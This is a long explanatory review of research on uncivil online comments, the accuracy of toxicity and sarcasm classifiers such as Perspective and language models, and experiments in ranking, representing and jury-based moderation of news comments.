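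In the first experiment, with 235 people, both versions had the same number of uncivil comments, but one put them at the top and the other at the bottom. The researchers' estimates imply that participants chose the version with the uncivil comments at the top about 35% of the time. (The paper calls such threads 55% less likely to be chosen, but 35% against 65% is only about 45% less likely.)

In the second experiment, with 282 people, the number of uncivil comments could differ too. The published estimates imply the following chances that participants would choose a thread:

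| Uncivil comments out of five | Uncivil comments last | Uncivil comments first |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 76% |
| Two | 59% | 53% |
| Three | 45% | 39% |
| Four | 26% | 22% |

Moving the uncivil comments to the bottom raised a thread's chances by 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with about 13 to 23 points for replacing one of them with a civil comment. A site that only ranks uncivil comments lower would therefore benefit much less than one that removes them, at least in threads short enough for people to read to the end.

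The participants were stating a preference, and the researchers had removed partisan cues such as Donald Trump's name from the stories. Lu and colleagues describe earlier findings, which were mostly about political content, as mixed because some studies found that incivility increased engagement. In the browser experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on Facebook. This result and the stated preference can both be true if people choose a civil thread when asked but get drawn into uncivil ones they come across.

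Rude comments may also lower readers' opinion of the journalism above them. In the 2023 study, 291 people read stories from the Associated Press, an American news agency, with uncivil comments underneath. Those who already knew the agency had rated its news 3.82 out of 5 beforehand, and they rated the stories 3.40. That drop is weak evidence because people first rated the agency's news in general and then rated four particular stories, and no group read the stories without uncivil comments.

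The researchers also varied the share of uncivil comments at random, which is a better test. The estimated rating fell from 3.55 when one comment in five was uncivil to 3.25 when four were. Even this may overstate the effect on participants' opinion of the journalism. Two of the five statements they rated were that the story did not insult or discriminate and that it was harmless for children, and some people may have answered with the comments in mind. Lu and colleagues cite a similar finding by Masullo and colleagues, that a higher share of uncivil comments made a news outlet seem less credible. Two German studies had conflicting results on whether uncivil comments also hurt well-known news brands or only unknown ones.

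Rudeness also harms the commenter's own case. In experiments by Popan, Coursey and colleagues, people thought uncivil political discussions contained much less rational argument, even when the arguments were relatively strong. A reader annoyed by "idiot" may give too little weight to the bridge commenter's hour-long bus journey. Annotators could react the same way when they label comments for constructiveness.

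### The case against treating rudeness as the harm

A critic of civility rules can accept all this evidence and still object that the rules suppress justified anger. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, by D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues, cites Ward's argument that civility can make people temper appropriate anger, and so conform to unjust arrangements instead of improving them. It also cites a paper by Davis and colleagues on how civility can favour avoiding difficult subjects such as racism.

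A rule against angry language can also have unequal effects even when it is applied evenly. Suppose a third of the comments from people who lost their bus contain swearing, compared with 5% of other comments. A ban on swearing would remove a larger share of the comments from the people who lost their bus, so readers of the thread would underestimate how many people the closure hurt.

Some angry comments could make the same point politely. The bridge comment, for example, loses nothing of substance without "idiot". This is harder when the complaint is itself an accusation. Someone who believes that a policy is racist, or that a minister lied about it, can soften the wording only by making a weaker claim. A site could therefore ban gratuitous insults with little harm to political argument, but a ban on everything that sounds hostile would do considerable harm.

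The other main objection is that politeness filters miss intolerance. *Reviewing the Performance of Automated Incivility Classifiers* (Bruns, 2024) summarises a talk by Rossini, whose project had students code more than 42,000 American and British tweets about immigration. Automated classifiers gave their highest toxicity scores to profanity and insults, but did not score discrimination, hostility or character assassination highly. Rossini argued that it is unclear whether profanity and insults harm democracy at all.

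This order is much like the one in the surveys by Kenski and colleagues. The classifiers seem to have learned ordinary people's idea of rudeness fairly well, so a site concerned mainly with intolerance would have to ask annotators a different question, not collect more labels of the same kind.

### Perspective on politicians and television news

Political scientists have often used Perspective's toxicity score to measure incivility. In 2025, Gervais, Dye and Chin tested it on tweets by members of the US Congress that people had coded for political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that its best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. A classifier would get that score if it found a third of the uncivil tweets and a third of its flags were right, or if it found every uncivil tweet but only one flag in five was right.

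That is close to what a site could achieve with no classifier at all. If a share p of the tweets is uncivil, flagging every tweet gives

F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

which is 0.33 when p is 20%. With fewer uncivil tweets, flagging everything would score lower, and Perspective's advantage would be larger. But even then most of its flags would be wrong or it would miss most of the incivility, or both.

Researchers still use the Perspective score to study politicians. Motte used it as the main measure of offensive communication in all tweets by members of Congress from June 2017 to December 2022, and added a second measure from a language model. Perspective is better suited to measuring offensive language than broader incivility, though it can still miss politely worded contempt.

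An F1 score doesn't show what kinds of mistake a classifier makes. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail, using February 2019 transcripts of *Hannity* on Fox News, *The Rachel Maddow Show* on MSNBC, and *PBS NewsHour*. One student read each transcript and marked turns that seemed especially civil or uncivil. Two other students then rated 219 segments of about 200 words for rudeness, hostility, quarrelsomeness and agitation. The average of these ratings ran from 1 (most civil) to 10.

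| | Fox News | MSNBC | PBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments: people's rating | 7.09 | 4.97 | 3.87 |
| Segments: Perspective's score | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Uncivil turns per programme, marked by a person | 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Turns per programme scoring 0.5 or more | 6.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

People rated PBS as more civil than MSNBC and Fox News, but Perspective scored it as less civil than MSNBC. Across segments, Perspective's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.51. The researchers chose many segments, especially from Fox News, because they contained an uncivil turn, so the segment ratings do not describe the programmes as a whole. The counts per programme avoid this problem but depend on one student's reading.

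Perspective did best on Fox News, where the incivility resembled online abuse. A passage that called journalists "psychos" and "too stupid to listen" scored 0.80. It did worst on MSNBC, where much of the incivility was sarcastic. In one segment, Maddow mocked President Trump for proposing Fourth of July fireworks, already an American tradition, by predicting he would next claim to have invented baseball, rap music and summer holidays. People rated the segment 7.63 for incivility, but Perspective gave it 0.10.

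A threshold low enough to catch the sarcasm would also have caught much of the most civil programme, on PBS. The three sarcastic MSNBC segments quoted in the paper scored between 0.10 and 0.15, while the average PBS segment scored 0.17.

PBS's scores were too high partly because its guests used strong words without being uncivil. One, from a school where there had been a shooting, called arming teachers the "stupidest thing" she had ever heard. Another said that life "sucks" after a disaster. The subjects that news programmes cover also affected Perspective's scores. Hede and colleagues put 2,671 words from the programmes into five neutral sentences, such as "They whispered … to themselves". Inoffensive words that raised the score of at least one sentence to 0.5 or more included "Muslim", "feminism", "women", "killed" and "hypocrisy".

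Another 325 inoffensive words, including "Democrats", "Republican", "voters", "religion", "lied" and "you", raised the score by less. Their average score could be as low as 0.11, compared with 0.09 for typical words. On a site that ranks comments by toxicity, a comment about religion and voters could therefore rank below an equally polite one about gardening.

If Perspective's 501-character limit already applied during the test, the service scored less than half of each segment and could have missed insults near the end. The limit would not explain why single inoffensive words raised the score.

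### Drag queens and white nationalists

Drag queens often trade elaborate insults as a show of wit and affection, and use words such as "bitch" as a greeting. In 2021, Dias Oliva and colleagues compared Perspective's toxicity scores for tweets by drag queens and white nationalists, and some of the drag queens scored higher. Hartmann and colleagues cite the study as evidence that Perspective gives reclaimed slurs toxicity scores that are too high.

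In an invented example, a fifth of a drag queen's tweets contain a friendly insult and score 0.9 for toxicity, while the rest score 0.1, giving an average of 0.26. A white nationalist uses slurs in only one tweet in twenty, and those tweets also score 0.9. The rest argue politely that some citizens do not belong in the country, and they score 0.15, so the average is about 0.19. The drag queen appears more toxic because friendly insults score much higher than polite intolerance.

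Comparing averages can't show how many individual scores are wrong, since drag queens can post abuse and white nationalists can post harmless tweets. Twitter may also have removed the white nationalists' worst posts before anyone collected them, which would make their remaining tweets look milder. To measure the errors, someone has to judge individual tweets, preferably a person who knows how the two people in the conversation normally talk to each other.

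If a site removes comments that score above a threshold, it may delete the teasing between two friends but keep a stranger's calm comment that they have no right to marry. Counting complaints would help, because the target of a friendly insult is unlikely to report it. But a third person might, and a hostile group could report the friends to get their comments removed.

### Why sarcasm fails in both directions

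Sarcasm usually means saying the opposite of what one thinks. A commenter who writes "Brilliant planning, as always" about the closed bridge is using words that mostly express praise, so a classifier that has learned from such words will probably give the comment a low toxicity score and might even promote it as a positive contribution. If the same person writes to a friend, "You absolute idiot, now I'll have to like your photos of the bridge", the hostile words are meant warmly. The classifier is likely to get both comments wrong, and changing the threshold to correct one kind of error makes the other more common.

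The text of a comment doesn't always contain enough information to show whether it is sarcastic. Suppose 100 people write "Great job on the bridge", of whom 70 are bus passengers being sarcastic and 30 are cyclists who like the new route. Any classifier given only those words must give all 100 comments the same score, so it will misclassify at least 30. To do better, it needs the earlier comments, the article or some information about the author.

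Speakers can signal sarcasm through tone of voice. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) combined text, sound and video to detect sarcasm in one English and one Chinese dataset, with F1 scores of 0.733 and 0.747. Leaving out the sound lowered these scores by 0.087 and 0.073, while leaving out the text lowered them by only 0.021 and 0.032. Comment sections provide only text and clues such as emojis. But the students who rated Maddow's programme recognised the sarcasm from transcripts, so text can be enough when it is 200 words long and the reader knows the background.

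Sites also need to decide what to do with sarcasm once they have found it. Some researchers' codebooks, including Seely's from 2017, count it as incivility, and the checklist for the *Globe and Mail* corpus listed it as a negative trait. Under such a standard, a model that detected sarcasm perfectly would flag more satire of politicians than Perspective does. The fireworks segment is contemptuous, but it is also political criticism of a president, and many editors would want to publish it.

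### Language models and the rest of the thread

Large language models can read a whole thread, which should help them detect sarcasm, but papers disagree about how well they do it. *RAM-SD* (2026) describes them as the state of the art, but says they are sensitive to the wording of the prompt and have trouble with cultural nuance. *Sarc7* (2025) says they generally perform poorly. Both could be right if earlier methods were even worse. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, concludes that making models larger does not guarantee that they understand implied meaning. It also notes that studies of Reddit stress the importance of the conversation and the user's history. These papers cover models that are now well behind the best ones.

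For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) collected chains of Reddit replies in six languages about events such as the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Three people judged each of about 2,900 test comments while able to see the conversation. They decided whether the comment could be toxic, whether it was toxic only because of rude words, and what it implied about whom.

One conversation follows a post about Ukrainians who joined a Pride parade in Warsaw. A user asks why the Ukrainians think it is acceptable to protest in a country that isn't theirs. The question contains no rude word, but the annotators found that it implied bad behaviour by the refugees. Another user answers, "Maybe they think human rights are for all humans", and later asks whether a guest who saw a rape in someone else's house should keep quiet because of whose house it is. The annotators labelled both replies as counterspeech.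 A classifier that reacts to individual words would probably score the rape comparison as far more toxic than the opening question, since "rape" was one of the words that raised Perspective's score in neutral sentences.

People find these judgements difficult too. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, averaged 0.42 on whether a comment might be toxic. It averaged only 0.19 on whether an implied insult was sarcastic, ranging from −0.07 in Turkish to 0.46 in Dutch. The sarcasm figures are rough because they cover only comments in which all three annotators saw a toxic implication, between 19 and 62 per language. Kappa would also be lower if few of those comments were sarcastic.

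Schouten and colleagues argue that many of the disagreements were not real. They re-examined 47 English comments, asking, for example, whom each one targeted and whether it described behaviour or character. Annotators had given identical answers 34% to 82% of the time, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and counted different but compatible answers as agreement, they agreed at least 72% of the time on every question. For example, a comment about Turkey's president can criticise both him and his government, so two annotators may name different targets and both be right. However, the annotators could see each other's answers when they made these corrections and judgements, which makes agreement easier to reach, and the check did not cover sarcasm.

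Language models did reasonably well on the task from instructions alone, but the researchers found a lot of room for improvement. A smaller model trained on labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, kept much of the larger models' performance at much lower cost. The smaller model could suit a newspaper with many comments and a small budget, although it would also learn GPT-4o's mistakes.

The test may be easier than a real comment section. To find enough toxic material, the researchers first used GPT-4o to screen reply chains for hate speech and kept the roughly 10% in which it detected some. Annotators therefore never saw a well-disguised insult if GPT-4o flagged nothing in the whole chain. The researchers expected to miss few insults this way, because language models tend to flag too much.

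A model given a written definition of incivility can still lack the context it needs to apply it. In *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025), researchers had GPT-4.1 score politicians' tweets from 0 (civil) to 3. They instructed it to count insults, contempt, profanity and attacks on an opponent's legitimacy as uncivil, but not criticism of policies or performance, and to judge only the author's manner, whether or not the claim was true. But the model received the tweets in batches of 50, without the politician's name, party or country, and had to give 0 to any tweet it could not evaluate. A politician's sarcastic "Great job, minister" in reply to news that the minister's new bridge had collapsed would therefore probably count as civil.

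## Experiments in ranking comments by quality

A site that ranks comments by quality doesn't delete any or notify anyone, but hardly any readers will see a comment ranked 400th. Böwing and Gildersleve cite research that found users of some platforms viewed only 3% of the comments. At that rate, readers of an article with 1,000 comments would view about 30, so a comment moved from 20th place to 60th would lose most of its audience.

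The order of comments may also affect what people write next. Böwing and Gildersleve cite an experiment in which people who saw thoughtful comments wrote more thoughtfully. Promoting good comments could therefore improve a discussion in a way that removing bad ones doesn't, but only if readers also find the promoted comments better.

### Three rankings under two articles

In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity*, Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024) asked 460 American news readers to judge mock-ups of comment sections. The researchers worked at Jigsaw, which had built the classifiers. Each participant first saw comments on a *New York Times* list of the city's 100 best restaurants, then comments on an opinion article called "The Politics of Delusion Have Taken Hold". The real articles had 556 and 1,317 comments, but participants saw only ten for each, without votes or replies.

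The control group saw ten comments in the newspaper's own order, newest first. The other three groups saw the ten that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity and personal stories respectively. Jigsaw defines a curious comment as one that asks questions to understand a person or topic better, and a personal story as an experience of the writer or someone they know.

The table gives average answers about the politics article. Higher numbers mean more of the quality named.

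| Question | Newest first | Constructiveness | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a newcomer get hostile replies? (1–5) | 4.53 | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| Would others treat you with respect? (1–4) | 1.75 | 2.04 (not significant) | 2.07 |
| Informative (1–4) | 2.13 | 2.69 | 2.65 |
| Trustworthy (1–4) | 1.89 | 2.35 | 2.33 |
| Interesting (1–4) | 2.21 | 2.63 | 2.59 |
| Commenters' attitude to Republican voters (1–5) | 2.24 | 2.62 | no clear difference |

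The gains in informativeness and trustworthiness are about half a standard deviation, which is substantial for an intervention that changes which ten comments people see. The comment section still did not look welcoming. On the question about respect, a score of 2 means "not very confident", and on the question about hostile replies, a score of 4 means "somewhat likely".

A score of 3 was neutral, so under both orders participants thought the commenters disliked Republican voters, but they perceived less dislike when constructive comments came first. No ranking clearly changed how the commenters seemed to feel about Democratic voters.

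Ranking by personal stories made no clear difference to any answer about the politics article, where some participants thought the stories showed emotion or bias. Under the restaurant list, it raised the informativeness score by 0.31 from 2.98, and ranking by constructiveness raised it by 0.36. (The paper's text gives a lower average for personal stories than for the control, but its table of comparisons shows the rise.) Curious comments were less useful there because participants wanted recommendations, and one complained that "nobody [was] really giving any information". None of the rankings clearly changed any other answer about the restaurant comments.

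No ranking made people clearly more likely than the control group to look at the comments on a similar article in future. Constructive comments tended to be the longest, and some participants found them tiring. Their length may come from the training labels, since annotators of other datasets also favoured long comments when judging constructiveness.

The researchers tested six outcomes for the restaurant article and eight for the politics article, so a few differences could be due to chance. For the political comments, the results for informativeness and trustworthiness remain significant after correcting for this, but those for interest, respect and attitudes to Republicans do not. With both articles combined, the rankings had no clear effect on expected hostility.

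The larger problem is that each ranking supplied only one set of ten comments per article. More participants would give a better estimate of how people react to those ten comments, but not of how well the classifier works on other articles. The experiment also tested the choice of comments more than their order, since the groups saw different comments. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, replacing an uncivil comment had a much larger effect than moving it down the page.

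The control was also weak. It showed the newest comments first, regardless of quality, so almost any sensible selection might have beaten it. Saltz and colleagues did not test the most upvoted comments, the longest ones or the editors' picks. Their study is good evidence that some readers of a political article prefer comments chosen by these classifiers to the newest ones, but it can't show that a newspaper needs the classifiers to get that improvement.

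### What editors and readers of *Der Standard* prefer

Böwing and Gildersleve's study of *Der Standard* covers far more articles (5,874) and compares many more ways of ordering comments. The researchers used the comments pinned by staff and volunteers, and the votes of registered users, to work out what each group favours. They did not run an experiment on readers.

The researchers estimated how each feature of a comment relates to its chance of being pinned and to its upvotes relative to its downvotes, holding the other features constant. For most features, the table shows the change in each outcome associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature.

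| Feature of the comment | Odds that editors pin it | Upvotes relative to downvotes |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +73% | −3% |
| Harder to read | +14% | −2% |
| More positive tone | +15% | +4% |
| Addresses someone as "you" | +24% | −20% |
| Author has more followers | +11% | +18% |
| More similar to the article | no clear difference | +4% |
| Posted later | −70% | +3% |

The two columns can be compared by direction but not by size, because one concerns odds and the other a ratio of votes. Editors and readers both favour positive comments and well-known authors. Editors also favour comments that are complex, early or addressed directly to someone, whereas readers lean slightly towards simpler language and comments close to the article's subject. The strong result for early comments may reflect when editors look at a discussion more than what they prefer.

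The overlap between pinned comments and readers' favourites, about 60% when measured by upvotes alone, falls to 55% after subtracting downvotes.

### How the order changes the discussion

Böwing and Gildersleve devised a measure called FORUM to compare orderings. At each position, it compares the comments shown so far with what a random order would have shown on average. The best possible order scores 1, a random one 0 and the worst −1. FORUM is the average of these scores over the positions the researcher is interested in.

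For example, four comments have relevance scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a ranking puts the 3 first and the 4 second. A random order would average 2.5 per comment. After one comment, the ranking is 0.5 above random and the best order would be 1.5 above, so the ranking scores 0.33. After two comments, its total relevance equals that of the best order, so it scores 1. Its FORUM score for the first two positions is the average of these two scores, 0.67.

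*Der Standard* shows pinned comments first, then the rest from newest to oldest, with replies underneath. This order was close to random on all four features the researchers measured. The next table shows how two changes to a random order affected the first ten comments.

| Change | Varied vocabulary | Difficulty | Relevance | Positive tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order by predicted upvotes | +0.42 | +0.27 | +0.30 | −0.12 |
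| Pin the editors' picks | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 | no notable change |

Editors and readers both prefer positive comments, but the model that predicts upvotes ranks them lower, probably because it did not learn from downvotes. A comment one standard deviation more positive gets about 2% fewer upvotes but 6% fewer downvotes, so readers like it slightly better on balance. Ranking by upvotes minus downvotes was one of the few rules that slightly favoured positive comments over the whole discussion.

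Simple layout choices also mattered. Hiding replies raised relevance by 0.18, more than pinning did, because replies tend to discuss other comments rather than the article. However, combining two changes could weaken or even reverse their separate effects. The figures also come from reordering old comments, and people would probably write and vote differently if *Der Standard* actually changed its ranking.

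A ranking by votes also depends on who votes. Women make up 45% of *Der Standard*'s online readers but only 20% of its active commenters. If its voters resemble its commenters, men's preferences count for much more than their share of the readership.

### Reserving room for large groups of readers

However a site scores comments, the top places can all go to comments that please the same people. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025) propose a minimum guarantee against this. They use a rule called justified representation, which comes from the theory of electing committees.

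When a site shows k comments to n readers, the rule applies to every group of at least n/k readers who all approve of the same comment. At least one member of each such group must approve of a comment that the site shows. With 100 readers and four comments shown, the rule applies to such groups of 25 or more.

In the bridge discussion, the 100 readers might divide like this:

| Comments | Who approves of them | Quality scores |
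|---|---|---|
| Four arguments for closing the bridge | The same 60 readers | 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 |
| A complaint about lost trade | 10 shopkeepers | 0.80 |
| "Only an idiot would shut the bridge…" | 30 bus passengers | 0.70 |

Ranking by quality alone shows the four arguments for closure. This breaks the rule, because the 30 bus passengers agree on a comment and none of them approves of any of the comments shown. Replacing the weakest of the four with the bus passenger's comment fixes this and lowers the total quality score by 4%, from 3.48 to 3.34. The shopkeepers' comment scores higher than the bus passenger's, but ten readers are too few for the rule to guarantee them a place.

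Although the rule requires only one satisfied member in a group, it also applies to every group of 25 within the 30 bus passengers. If one passenger happens to like an argument for closure, the other 29 still have a claim. The rule is satisfied only when no more than 24 of them approve of none of the comments shown. A site can check this by taking each comment it left out and counting the people who approve of it but of none of the comments shown. If any count reaches 25, the selection fails.

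The rule still doesn't protect groups below the cut-off, even if there are many of them. It also protects readers' opinions rather than writers, so it doesn't directly correct a model that marks down comments in African American English.

### What the guarantee costs

In theory, the cost in quality has no upper limit if the score depends only on a comment's text, since every comment that a large group likes might score close to zero. The cost is limited when readers fall into a few groups and everyone in each group approves of at least one comment in common. With g such groups, a site can reserve one place for each and fill the other k − g with the highest-scoring comments. The best score without the rule is then at most

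k ÷ (k − g)

times the best score with it. With ten places and two groups, this is 10/8, or 1.25, so the rule costs at most a fifth of the total score.

Revel and colleagues experimented with answers to ten questions about campus protests. The answers came from two sessions of about 300 people each on Remesh, a service that organisations use to collect opinions. Participants wrote answers and voted on other people's. The researchers then used three scores to pick eight answers to each question. The first score was the number of people who approved. The second was approval across left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants, and the third was an average of seven Perspective scores for qualities such as curiosity, reasoning and respect.

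| Score | Questions where the top eight already met the rule | People with no answer they approved of, without and with the rule | Score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total approval | 3 of 10 | 18%, 5% | about 5% |
| Approval across political groups | 5 of 10 | 15%, 4% | about 6% |
| Perspective's positive qualities | 10 of 10 | 4%, 2% | about 15% |

The last figure, 15%, overstates how much quality the rule sacrifices. Perspective's top eight already met the rule for every question, so keeping them would have lost no quality. The loss comes from the researchers' shortcut for finding a suitable set, which first picks answers that represent many people, whatever their quality, and considers quality only when filling the remaining places. In the bridge example, it could start with the argument that scores 0.84 instead of the one that scores 0.90, because the same 60 readers approve of both. A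 site could avoid much of this loss by checking its normal ranking first and changing it only when it fails the rule.

Surprisingly, a score based only on text represented people better than one based on their approval. This may be because most people like respectful, well-reasoned answers. But each participant voted on only a few answers, and Remesh's software predicted the rest of their votes. Revel and colleagues note that the software may have predicted more agreement with longer answers, which also get higher Perspective scores.

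A newspaper would also have to infer approval from upvotes and decide whether to count all its readers or only those who opened the article. The rule does not account for why people approve of a comment. If 25 readers all like a racist comment and nothing else, they are entitled to have it included, so a site would have to remove comments that break its own rules before applying the guarantee.

Justified representation also doesn't constrain the order of the four comments. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes a stricter criterion that covers the whole ranking. If a group makes up 30% of readers and its members agree on enough comments, it should get as close as possible to 30% of the places at every depth of the ranking, such as 3 of the first 10 and 6 of the first 20.

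### Approval from opposed groups

Another approach rewards comments that people on different sides like. Facebook has used it to rank comments, and X uses it for Community Notes, short corrections that users write for misleading posts. In the simplest version, a comment's score is its approval rate in the group that likes it least. In a debate about closing a bridge, a comment that all the supporters of the closure like but none of the bus passengers do scores 0. Half of each group might like a proposal to close the bridge but run a shuttle bus, which would then score 0.5.

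This method can favour compromise comments so strongly that it leaves out people who do not like them. If the same half of each group likes all four top comments, 30 supporters of the closure approve of none of them, although they agree on several others. This violates justified representation, as the pure quality ranking did.

The ratings may also be biased. X's algorithm tries to allow for this by predicting each rating as

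general leniency + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's bias × note's bias)

The Community Notes algorithm can attribute a left-wing rater's approval of a left-wing note to bias, while it treats approval from both sides as a sign that the note is helpful. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the algorithm on simulated raters and notes whose true bias and helpfulness they knew.

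When every rater judged every note, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. When the ratings were as sparse and uneven as those on X, it left more than 40% unpublished in every scenario, and more than 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. When the notes themselves were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful. The algorithm did better when raters judged notes from the other side than when they kept to notes from their own side.

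Deliberate sabotage did more damage. The algorithm removes raters who often disagree with its decisions, but this protection failed once about 12% of raters, without needing to coordinate, consistently marked down notes they recognised as helpful. The algorithm then published no helpful notes.

These simulations are of fact-checking notes, and a ranking would push a good comment down rather than withhold it. But the shortage of ratings could be at least as serious for comments. Half of the comments at *Der Standard* got three votes or fewer, which makes it hard to separate a comment's merit from its voters' politics.

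### Field experiments

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five rankings with 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what a randomly chosen majority of them saw. Two of the rankings used Jigsaw's classifiers and reordered both posts and comments, without adding or removing any.

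The first moved up items that scored well for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The second did the same but also moved down items that scored highly for faults such as insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage. On average, each moved an item by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50.

The main outcome was polarisation, measured by how much better people felt about their own party than about the other one.

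| | Promote good items | Promote good items, demote toxic ones |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,312 | 1,400 |
| Polarisation, in standard deviations | −0.015 (not significant) | −0.042 |
| Minutes a day on Facebook | −0.30 (not significant) | −0.37 |
| Minutes a day on Reddit | −0.19 (not significant) | −0.22 |
| Minutes a day on X | +0.15 (not significant) | +0.48 |

The difference between the two rankings could be due to chance, so the data don't show that promoting good comments achieves nothing unless a site also demotes bad ones. Both effects on polarisation are small, and neither ranking clearly changed people's well-being, their empathy for the other party or their support for political violence. But the second ranking did not clearly reduce the total time people spent on the three platforms, so a company might be able to adopt it without losing much business.

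The main drawback for news sites is that the experiment changed posts and comments together, so the whole effect could have come from the posts. Many people dropped out, and only 3,739 completed the final survey, though dropout was similar in the groups with changed and unchanged feeds. Jigsaw paid part of the costs, and Saltz and Acosta helped to build the two rankings, so this is not an independent test of their earlier findings.

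The researchers dropped Jigsaw's "nuance" score, one of the seven that Revel and colleagues had averaged, because it mostly detected long comments. They also dropped the profanity score because it flagged too many constructive items, which a ranking that penalised swearing would have pushed down.

*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) reports another field experiment, which isolated the effect of comments but varied their opinion rather than their quality. The researchers paid Facebook to show posts to people who had not seen them before. A post appeared at random with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. The users did not know that they were in an experiment. The effect of the comments depended on which side they took and on who was reading. In a separate survey experiment modelled on the Facebook one, opposing comments made Democrats angrier and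 less curious than they made Republicans.

Most sites show more than two comments at the top of a page. A quality ranking that happens to favour one side's comments could therefore change how people react to an article, even if every comment it promotes is well written. Before adopting such a ranking, a site could compare the balance of opinion in the top few comments with the balance under its existing order.

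## Letting the operator choose the standard: juries and written rules

A site that adopts a ready-made classifier also adopts the judgements of the people who labelled its training data. Two newer designs let the site's operator choose the standard instead. In one, a model predicts how each annotator would judge a comment, and the operator decides whose predicted votes count. In the other, the operator gives a language model a written policy, and the model judges whether the comment breaks it.

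### Predicting each juror's vote

In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues built the first design on survey data from Kumar and colleagues, who had five people rate each of 107,620 comments for toxicity from 0 to 4. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two annotators disagreed 36% of the time, and standard training would average out those disagreements.

Their model works much like a film recommender, which uses your other ratings and those of similar viewers to predict how you would rate a film. It represents the comment's text, the annotator, and the annotator's race, gender, politics and other traits as lists of numbers, and learns how these combine to produce a rating. A film recommender can usually use other viewers' ratings of the same film, but nobody has rated a new comment, so the model has to rely on how people rated comments with similar text.

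The system reaches a verdict in four steps:

1. The operator fills the seats of a jury, 12 by default, by specifying traits such as "Black woman" or "conservative".
2. The model predicts every annotator's rating of the comment.
3. The system draws 100 juries at random that fit the specification, and averages the predicted ratings within each.
4. It returns the median of the 100 averages, and shows how many of the juries would have decided differently.

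Suppose members of group A find the bridge comment toxic 70% of the time, and members of group B 20% of the time. In a jury with ten members of A and two of B, an average of 62% of the votes would be "toxic", or (10 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.2) ÷ 12.

| Jury | Expected "toxic" votes | Chance that one such jury has a "toxic" majority |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from A, 2 from B | 62% | 73% |
| 4 from A, 8 from B | 37% | 7% |

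The last column assumes that jurors vote independently. More than a quarter of juries of the first kind would not produce a "toxic" majority, so a single draw could mislead the operator.

The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse its decision. In this example, group A would need eight of the 12 seats, which would bring the expected share of "toxic" votes to 53%. An operator who learns that moving one seat would change the decision might send the comment to a human moderator.

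The jury can also vary with the subject. In one example in the paper, women get six seats if a post contains "#metoo". This automates the idea of sending comments to people likely to understand them, although a keyword rule would miss coded insults.

### Groups tell the model less than individuals do

Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions on 5,000 new comments. A standard classifier, which predicts the same rating for every annotator, missed individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding information about annotators' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding information about the individual annotator reduced it to 0.61. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 with the standard classifier to 0.65 with the full model.

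An annotator's past ratings therefore helped more than their group traits, yet operators will mostly choose jurors by group. To help them, the interface shows how each juror compares with the rest of their group.

An error of 0.61 is also large when the line between toxic and acceptable is at 1. Averaging a jury's ratings cancels out some of that error. On 550 comments that ten people had rated, the model missed the average rating by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

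### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 volunteer moderators, nearly all from the chat service Discord, to each compose a jury for an imaginary platform. They could analyse 16 of the juries. The people who had labelled the training data were 74% white. Compared with that group, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members.

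Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation. Ten prioritized groups that the sample comments had targeted, so they might have chosen different juries after seeing different comments.

On average, the moderators' juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Annotators disagreed about the reversed comments 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest. But the juries also used a new model, which predicted ordinary panels better than the standard classifier did, so some decisions would probably have changed even with the original mix of annotators. Isolating the effect of the moderators' choices would require comparing their juries with one that matched the training data, using the same model for both.

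Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could fill a jury with racists, or blame the jury for an unpopular decision. They want operators to publish the make-up of their juries so that users can object to it. They also warn that the system needs private facts about annotators, such as their sexual orientation, which an attacker might recover. The jurors never deliberate, because the system adds up their predicted first reactions, so one juror cannot persuade another that "idiot" was meant as a joke.

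### Using the targeted group's judgement

An operator might decide that the people a comment is about should judge it, and *ModelCitizens* provides labels for this. Its 828 American annotators rated statements about eight groups. Each statement received three ratings from members of the group it was about and three from outsiders.

Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of items. Outsiders were stricter more often overall, including on statements about Jewish people, but on statements about Asian people they more often missed harm that members saw. Neither group was clearly stricter on statements about Latino, Mexican or Muslim people. With only three ratings from each group, chance must account for some of these differences.

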